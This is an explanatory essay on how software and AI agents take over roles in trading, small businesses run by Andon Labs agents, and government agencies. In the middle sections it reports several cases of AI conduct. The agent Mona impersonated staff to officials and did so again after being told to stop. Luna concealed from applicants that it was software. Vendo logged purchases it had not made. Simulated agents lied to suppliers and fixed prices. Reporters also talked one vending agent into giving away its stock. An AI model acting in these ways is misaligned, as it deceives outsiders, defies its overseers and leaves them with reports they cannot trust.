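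Nearly five years later, in April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against the trader Navinder Sarao, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges included spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others while intending to cancel them, and he later pleaded guilty to two counts. Prosecutors could bring that case because Sarao had meant to deceive people. A badly chosen setting, or several firms' programs reacting to one another, is much harder to prosecute.

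### Halts, limits and Knight Capital

The SEC and the exchanges quickly extended the idea of the five-second pause to individual shares. Under the new circuit breakers, trading in a share stopped across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. According to Misunderstood Finance (2010), a blog that reprints this part of the official report, the SEC approved the breakers for S&P 500 shares in June 2010 and for about a thousand large companies that September. Even with these breakers in place, the prices of many exchange-traded funds again diverged from the value of their holdings on 24 August 2015.

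In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies even when customers direct their own trading under a broker's identification, so a registered firm is responsible for the controls even if someone else wrote the trading program.

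Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on Knight's order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

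The new code went live on 1 August. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

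Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and could not stop an order. The unwanted shares were building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to the router. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

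This case complicates the idea that liability keeps people involved. Knight lost $460 million of its own money, and the SEC thought a simple second look at the installation could have caught the missed server. At $30, that check would have paid for itself if it had one chance in 15 million of preventing the loss, so competition on cost doesn't explain why it was missing. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when it traded on leftover test data, and had fixed only that particular fault.

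The SEC could easily identify who was responsible because the rule already specified it. Knight was the only respondent. It accepted a censure and a $12 million fine, as the law firm Seward & Kissel reported, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay for an independent review of its controls. The chief executive had signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" for complying with the rule but did not certify that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional mistake and did not charge him.

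### What people lost and what they kept

| Role | What software took over | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Quoting prices, carrying out trades | Writing, testing and installing the software |
| Decision-maker | The price and timing of each order | Choosing strategies and limits, returning after a halt |
| Counterparty | Splitting up and routing orders | Deciding what to buy or sell |
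| Overseer | Stopping trading at a preset threshold | Setting the threshold, cancelling trades, investigating |
| Owner | Nothing | Profits, losses, and being sued or fined through the firm |

Most of the work people kept happens before trading starts or after it stops. While the programs are running, people at best monitor them and step in when something goes wrong, and they did this badly in both crises. In the 2010 flash crash, many market-makers withdrew when others most needed them, and in 2012 Knight's engineers made the fault worse. The five-second halt in 2010 worked better because people had designed it beforehand, when they had time to think.

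### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Trading supports the argument about competition in one respect. Nobody decided that people should stop quoting prices. Each firm bought speed for its own reasons, and people could no longer earn a living by quoting prices more slowly. The crash also showed how quickly a human fallback can fail. Any institution that relies on people to take over when its agents fail needs enough staff for the worst day, and paying that many people on ordinary days is the kind of cost that competition removes.

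But people were pushed out of only the fast jobs. More than a decade after software took over most market-making, people still own the firms, choose the strategies and answer to regulators. This counts against the stronger forecasts, in which losing one role leads to losing the rest, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because trading programs are narrow. Waddell & Reed's program could only sell futures at a set rate, so it could never have replaced the people who chose its settings. An AI agent can write code, set limits and draft compliance reports, which are the jobs that people in trading moved into.

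The safeguards are also harder to apply to AI agents. A five-second halt worked because the E-Mini traded on one exchange, with one clock and one set of rules. Shares trade on many venues, so the SEC had to coordinate the later circuit breakers. Agents that buy from thousands of separate shops have no common venue where anyone could halt trading.

A registered broker also has to stand between a trading program and a US stock exchange, whereas an agent with a digital wallet can pay for data or computing time without one. The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades that evening because they kept the records and had a rule for clear errors. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, whose instructions included "make no mistakes". In February 2026 it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it had, which it said was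 worth about a quarter of a million dollars.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Several US brokers now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Public began in March 2026, Robinhood in May and Coinbase in June. The head of the US business at the trading platform Moomoo said agents could account for about 20 per cent of its volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. These agents read news and data, choose trades and place them, so although they do not compete in microseconds, they are taking over decisions that the earlier software left to people.

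The brokers have copied some safeguards from professional trading. Coinbase customers can cap the size of trades, and Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade. But Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood treats a connected agent as a third-party tool that it does not control, supervise or audit, and that customers accept all the risk. The market access rule would still require a broker to block orders that exceeded its limits, but it would not protect a customer whose agent made a foolish trade within them.

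US regulators have so far relied on their existing rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on AI and algorithmic tools, as the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel explains in *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025). FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published that December, warned that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user meant to authorise. In March 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the agency's mandate technology-neutral and said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. That covers fraud committed with an agent, but an unintended error may not count as misconduct.

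In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC Chair Atkins 13 questions about this, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and urged him to revisit the withdrawn proposal. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once, a risk that researchers have begun to test with language models in simulated markets.

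In November 2026, four British regulators said that organisations deploying autonomous agents remain responsible for complying with existing rules (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). That clearly makes a firm like Knight responsible for its own agents, but it is less clear which organisation is deploying the agent when a customer connects one company's agent to an account at another.

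## Can AI agents run a company without human decisions today?

AI agents can make most of the routine decisions in a small business, but nobody has yet shown that they can run one at a profit without people correcting them. A trading program has one narrow job, while running a shop involves choosing stock, hiring staff, dealing with the tax office and noticing problems such as a delivery driver who has no key.

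Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents real money and premises and reports what they do. It is not neutral, since its main business is testing models for AI companies before release. In its first trial, an AI model ran a shop, and Anthropic, which made the model, was Andon Labs' partner.

### The office fridge

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes on its balance and took requests over Slack, a workplace chat service. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

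Claudius found unusual products quickly and refused orders for dangerous ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only noted the request. It sold tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for a cola next to a staff fridge that held the same cola for free. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, though they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

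Anthropic's second-phase report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes giving the agent, Claudius, newer models, customer-tracking software and a display of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes higher, slower and more realistic.

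An AI "chief executive" helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. If a firm replaces a $30 human check with a second agent for $1, the second agent may likewise miss the errors that the first one makes.

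People remained involved in decisions throughout. Claudius could not make payments, so a person confirmed every purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as its security guard at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

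The business was also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine. Less friendly customers did more damage, and Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

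The agents had looked much better in simulation. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, leading models of 2025 made thousands of dollars on average, against $844 for a human baseline, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs. Some of the models' success came from conduct that would be illegal in a real market. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rival agents. Beating the human score is also weak evidence that an agent could run a shop in an office where people enjoy tricking it.

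By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought the real vending business had caught up, and he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he did not think people could do much better. The article includes no accounts to check this against. It also describes another agent, Vendo, that struggled with a larger job, although software is supposed to be better than a person at handling dozens of requests at once. About 25 Fortune journalists asked Vendo to buy things for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before.

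### The shop in Cow Hollow

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Observer reports that the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, found contractors, and hired two full-time workers after about 20 interviews. It did not always tell applicants that it was software. One reason it gave was that telling them would deter good candidates.

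Andon Labs employs the two workers itself and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs' staff, who can step in over Slack. So people monitor most decisions and sometimes take part in them directly.

The workers also decide which of Luna's instructions to follow. According to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, one clerk sometimes ignores a request to check the back room because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He called Luna a "decent manager", but also said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

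Customers have to tell Luna, the AI agent, by telephone what they want to buy. When a reporter from the news site SFGate asked for a can of Olipop, the reporter was told that the shop did not sell lollipops. According to Sources, Andon Labs requires the call because it wants people to experience buying from an AI. The clerk could have taken the money faster, so an owner trying to make money would not use the agent for this job.

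### Where the $100,000 went

Etailment reported that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. By then the shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Etailment does not specify whether rent and wages came out of the budget, but given these figures, the budget can't have covered all of them.

| Five months of Andon Market | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in the budget | About $40,000 |
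| Sales | About $20,000 |
| Most the shop can have spent from its own money | About $60,000 |
| AI | About $20,000 |
| Rent at $7,500 a month | $37,500 |
| Two full-time workers at $20 an hour (illustrative) | About $35,000 |

Rent and AI together come to $57,500. If the shop paid for both, it would have only $2,500 left for five months of wages, stock and fittings. That is far too little, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs from elsewhere. Rent, AI and two workers at $20 an hour would have cost about $92,500 before any stock, leaving the shop with at most $27,500.

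The sales figure may be too high. SFGate's reporter, who visited in September, described revenue as "lagging far behind" the cost of the AI, whereas etailment reported that the two were roughly equal. Either way, sales of around $4,000 a month fell short of Luna's forecast. In the spring, Observer reported, Luna estimated monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000 against operating costs of about $14,300. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna expected a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

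The shop's sales of $4,000 a month would not have covered its rent, even if the staff, the stock and the AI had been free. Luna was partly to blame. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and much of the stock came from Amazon, where customers could order it themselves. But many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager and the same budget, so the trial can't show how much of the shortfall came from Luna's management and how much from the idea for the shop.

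### The employee who was late

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that Luna had fired one of its workers. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, but had stopped applying it. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

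The question put to Luna, the AI store manager, after 17 late shifts probably suggested the expected answer. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) also thought the company had led Luna to the decision. People raised the matter, approved the outcome and ended the contract, so the dismissal involved human decisions.

Stan reports that Luna gave months of warnings and extra training, while etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning. The two accounts may cover different workers or periods, but both describe a lenient manager. Luna was still lenient in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. It recorded "no issue" after an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. In hiring, Luna recommended a candidate for the vacancy who had missed the first interview.

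News Anyway quotes Petersson as saying that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner and that the experiment gave no sign of a more ruthless manager. But this leniency may not last. Etailment reports that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon Labs' tests, and Petersson told Inc. magazine that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless. A shop that depended on its profits would have a reason to choose such a model.

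Workers may also need protection from a lenient manager. Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna, the AI manager, did not reliably follow labour law unless employees noticed the problem themselves, according to etailment, which cites Spiegel Online.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by Mona, an AI agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got a food-handling permit, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. The café took in about 10,000 kronor, or just over $1,000, in its first week.

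| Date (2026) | Position |
|---|---|
| April, first week | Sales of about $1,000 |
| Mid-May | Sales of over $5,700 in total; under $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000 |
| June | 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 (about $28,000) |
| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The May figures are from Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss*, which adds that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) took the June figures from a screen on the café wall and gives a larger starting sum, without explaining the difference. Setup costs cannot explain the November results. By then, Mona's AI costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

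Mona's ordering was erratic. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days ordered the bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes her telling the Associated Press that Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside the window. A paper stock list would solve this for a human manager, and better record-keeping helped Claudius.

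Andon Labs later switched Mona to GPT-5.5. A barista told Nextgov/FCW that the agent became more of a micromanager, checking stock down to the box. Most of the menu was still unavailable on the day of the visit. Mona had also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver could not get in, and booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. The Tico Times' *Sweden Experiments with a Cafe Run Entirely by AI* (2026) reports, however, that Mona messages a barista at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests, and often asks him to advance money for purchases. His pay is good, and Andon Labs says it would have intervened if it weren't.

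Some of Mona's errors also wasted outsiders' time. Mona sent the police a sketch of the café's outdoor seating without having seen the street, and they returned it for correction. After ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several e-mails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. The café's losses also understate the resources it uses, because the screen on its wall shows every krona Mona spends but none of the time that suppliers and police officers lose.

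### Steps that need a person's name

Swedish businesses rely on BankID, a digital ID tied to a person. Mona couldn't use BankID and chose suppliers that didn't require it. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that this led Mona to sign a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. People took over where BankID was unavoidable, as in registering the business and filing taxes. Here the design of the rules and interfaces excluded AI agents rather than people, and the exclusion worked.

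Nothing checked the sender's identity when the AI agent Mona applied for a licence to serve alcohol. It wrote to the authorities in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would take a message from a human more seriously. Andon Labs told it to stop and it promised to, but soon afterwards it sent another message in a different colleague's name. An official who wanted to hold the sender accountable would have started with someone who had not written the email.

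The same question applies to an Ohio company that an AI agent called Manfred reportedly formed. Forming a company mostly means filling in a form and paying a fee, which is much easier than running one. Ohio requires a company to name a person or business in the state that will accept legal papers for it. The US tax authority issues an employer number only to a business that names a human being as its "responsible party". If Manfred's company has such a number, either somebody agreed to be that person or somebody was named without their consent. Delaware's 2026 draft bill would create a kind of company for an agent to manage.

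### Digital work and simulated companies

Agents do better when the whole job can be done on a computer and somebody else has defined it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

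An agent that fails more than half the time can still save money. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while an agent's attempt costs $20 and half an hour of checking costs $30. The buyer tries the agent first and pays the freelancer if the result is not good enough. If the agent succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, the average project costs $635, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 per cent, it costs about $402. The buyer breaks even at a success rate of 8.3 per cent. If these prices are realistic, agents passed that rate during the year between the two results.

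The saving depends on whether the buyer can recognise a good result in half an hour. Freelance projects suit this because the client describes the job at the start and gets a result to check. Luna had no such client. Nobody could have told it in April whether a shelf of candles was the right choice, and the evidence came in slowly, from customers not buying anything.

Some researchers are trying to teach agents this slower kind of decision in simulation. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer in which AI agents fill the permanent roles. The agents discuss advertising and prices, and their approved decisions go into a simulated market. The market has 1,000 search queries, 316 of them from Amazon's autocomplete, and competitors that can match a price cut. Shocks such as tariff changes occur whether or not the firm acts. The agents have to infer from sales how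 much customers value price against quality. Researchers can also save the state of the market and replay it with a different decision, which no real company can do.

Zeng and colleagues report that the agents in the MiniCorp simulation coordinated across roles and adjusted to market changes. When they had explicit long-term guidance, the agents kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early results. In a real company, a human owner or chief executive usually supplies that guidance. The simulated company also has no baristas or alcohol licence, and Zeng and colleagues warn that agents may learn quirks of a simulator that do not carry over to real markets. MiniCorp's main use for now is to produce training data, because real companies rarely share their internal records.

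### Which roles the agents took, and what they cost

Andon Labs describes its shops as having no human decision-makers. That description is fairly accurate for ordering and pricing, but not for decisions with legal consequences.

| Role | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nothing | Put up the money, bore the losses, could change the model or close the business |
| Decision-maker | Stock, prices, opening hours, choice of staff | Approved the dismissal, corrected legal errors |
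| Worker | Ordering, rotas, bookkeeping, interviews | Served customers, restocked, took deliveries |
| Counterparty | Bought from suppliers, sold by telephone | Were the customers, suppliers and officials |
| Overseer | Alerts; an AI chief executive that helped little | Watched the agents and stepped in |

Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop and that the shop's success or failure was "on me". Legally, the shop is a subsidiary of a company that Andon Labs owns outright. Luna can't lose anything if the shop closes, but Andon Labs would still owe the landlord rent.

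Whether the agents were cheaper than people depends on which costs are counted. Luna's AI bill came to about $4,000 a month, $1,200 less than the roughly $5,200 a full-time human manager would cost at $30 an hour. But the bill excludes the time Andon Labs' staff spend monitoring Luna, handling the dismissal and correcting legal mistakes. At $60 an hour, 20 hours of this work a month would cancel the saving. A shop with $4,000 in monthly sales would not normally hire a full-time manager, because the owner would do the job unpaid.

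The café's AI bill is hard to judge for a similar reason. Fewer than ten purchases a day would not cover a human manager's salary either. If the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye measured, Luna's $4,000 would fall to about $300 within a year. Andon Labs has so far moved to newer models instead of taking these savings, which would not bring in customers anyway.

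These trials also can't show whether competition would remove the people who remain. Andon Labs runs them as research and can keep a shop that loses money open until its lease ends, whereas an ordinary owner would have closed it or gone back to making the decisions. Petersson expects the real threat to come from new companies with almost no people. He told Lichtenberg that agents were ready to run a vending business now, but were perhaps two years from running something like Walmart. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind its shops, so other owners will be able to try running businesses this way with their own money.

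## Could public bodies be run by agents?

A tax office cannot go bankrupt or lose customers to a faster rival, so the competition that might remove people from firms does not reach it directly. Public bodies still face budget cuts, applications that arrive faster than staff can decide them, and ministers who worry that other countries are modernising sooner. These pressures are weaker than the threat of bankruptcy, so governments have more freedom than firms to keep people in their institutions. But bad systems also last longer in public bodies, because people treated badly by a benefits agency usually have no other agency to apply to, while hotel guests can go elsewhere.

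### What a wrong refusal costs an agency

The earlier example of a $30 check works out differently in a benefits office. Suppose software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims for a $5,000 benefit, and a human checker catches 70 per cent of those errors. Each check is worth $70 to claimants on average, but it costs the agency $100, because the agency pays that $70 in benefits as well as $30 for the checker.

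Appeals do not necessarily fix this. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, and each appeal costs the agency another $2,000, a wrong refusal saves the agency $5,000 and costs it $700 on average. The agency therefore has a financial reason not to check its decisions, whereas the firm in the earlier example merely had too little reason to check. Officials seldom think only about money, because they care about the law, their reputations and often the claimants. But claimants' protection depends on those concerns outweighing the financial incentive.

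### Why states need people

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would hold for long. In their account, states treat citizens tolerably well largely because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff the offices and the army, and mostly obey the law without being forced. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend the vote if it needs willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse.

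AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines produced most of the output, taxes would come mainly from AI profits, and the state would gain less from educating people. If software did the desk work and the surveillance, fewer officials could object to an order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that paying people an income from AI profits would not restore the balance, because the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens, who would have lost theirs over the state.

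The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore needs less from its population. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make this comparison when arguing for a tax on AI use. They add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments spend heavily on schools, health care and public-sector jobs. But their citizens cannot vote the government out, so the comparison better supports a forecast that people will lose influence than one that they will lose income.

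The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens citizens' influence over government is mixed. Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied a much longer period, starting in 1800 for some countries, and found that resource income did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only from the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept.

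Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy with a capable civil service, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana is a stronger counterexample. It found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Governments that depend on people can still mistreat them, as the Soviet Union did when it repressed the workers it needed. Pensioners in rich democracies take out more than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote.

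These cases suggest that established democratic institutions can survive the loss of a tax base, which is encouraging for today's democracies. They do not test whether those institutions could also survive the replacement of public officials by agents. Norway still relied on judges, clerks and police officers after it found oil, and votes count only if such people act on the result.

### Plans for agents that decide

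The United Arab Emirates, which has large oil revenues and no personal income tax, has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2026 it announced that half of its government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. As a deliberate substitute for competition, the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it.

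The steps since then have been more modest. In May the government launched agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, Dubai Media Office reported. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* describes the customer service agent as helping staff respond faster. By August the project had adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" and was working out how to classify tasks, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

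In November the cabinet approved a full strategy. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists the strategy's targets as models "supported by" agentic AI in half of operations, 80,000 employees trained and processing times at least halved. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the same technology "assistive AI". From March 2027 the public can use an agent called Mira, at first mainly for work permits, passports, health care and education.

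The April framework leaves open which of these descriptions is right, and so whether a person will still sign. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, says that 50 per cent is achievable if it means services that AI assists, but that trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Few people would miss a human signature on a passport renewal, but it matters who signed a work permit refusal, because the refusal can end a foreign worker's right to stay.

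### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had begun as the assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Kulveit and colleagues list incorruptibility among the incentives for states to use AI, since software does not take bribes or build a power base of its own.

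Diella has no legal office. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella. The decree, as quoted by The Independent, instead gave Rama "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW found no evidence that Diella was making decisions.

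A year later, Diella's procurement role was still in development and no named person was legally answerable for its decisions, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Rama is responsible for the system, but that does not help a losing bidder find out who decided a particular tender. The opposition took the question of accountability to the Constitutional Court, Arab News reported in *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*. Even if the software cannot be bribed, its developers and administrators can be, and the agency that built Diella is under investigation for suspected tender-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

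So people still award Albania's contracts. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has only set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, and retreated from the original idea. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as saying that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that he defended Diella at the United Nations in September 2026 as a way to make the state more accountable. If losing bidders can inspect every page, he may be right, though the accountability would come more from the open files than from the avatar.

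### Robodebt

The best evidence of what happens when a public body drops the human check comes from older cases involving much simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI in the modern sense. It compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips, the system divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights.

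Suppose someone is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having failed to report $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, it would bill them $6,500 even though they had reported everything correctly.

Officials had previously asked employers for the missing records. The new scheme left recipients to get the records themselves, and the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

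The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$971 million, including unwinding it, and saved about A$406 million, a loss that would probably have led a firm to stop sooner.

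### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system for checking childcare benefit applications kept people in the process. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received the score without any explanation.

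If a parent received €10,000 in benefit and could not prove they had paid a small part of their own share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. This rule came from the authority's and the courts' strict reading of the law, not from the model. The model helped determine which parents faced the rule, and officials applied it. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and has since recognised more than 40,000.

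*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and led the next government.

| Part of accountability | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
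| Identification | The commission named ministers and officials | The committee spread the blame over all branches of the state |
| Explanation | Public hearings | Public questioning of ministers and officials |
| Compensation | Refunds, A$112 million, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| Sanction | 12 officials found to have breached their code of conduct; those who had left could not be disciplined | The government's resignation; fines of €2.75 million and €3.7 million on the tax authority |

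Both states could pay sums that many companies could not have afforded. But the money came from taxpayers, and a fine on a tax authority moves money from one part of the state to another. Dutch prosecutors declined to investigate the authority because public bodies have immunity when they carry out state tasks. In Australia, the commission referred people for possible prosecution or other action. The national anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate them, then reversed its decision in February 2025. In both countries, people waited years for explanations and compensation, and sanctions on individuals were light.

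### What the law requires

Public bodies face legal limits that mostly don't apply to firms. Officials may use only the powers a law gives them, and may delegate them only as that law allows. Since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where a specific legal provision permits them and the official would have no discretion. Australia's benefits law goes further by treating a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head.

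Requiring a human to make decisions does not always protect citizens. An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, received a letter from the tax office that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then demanded the interest. An official had entered details into a template without reading the letter it produced. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not bind the office, because no person had gone through the mental process of making a decision.

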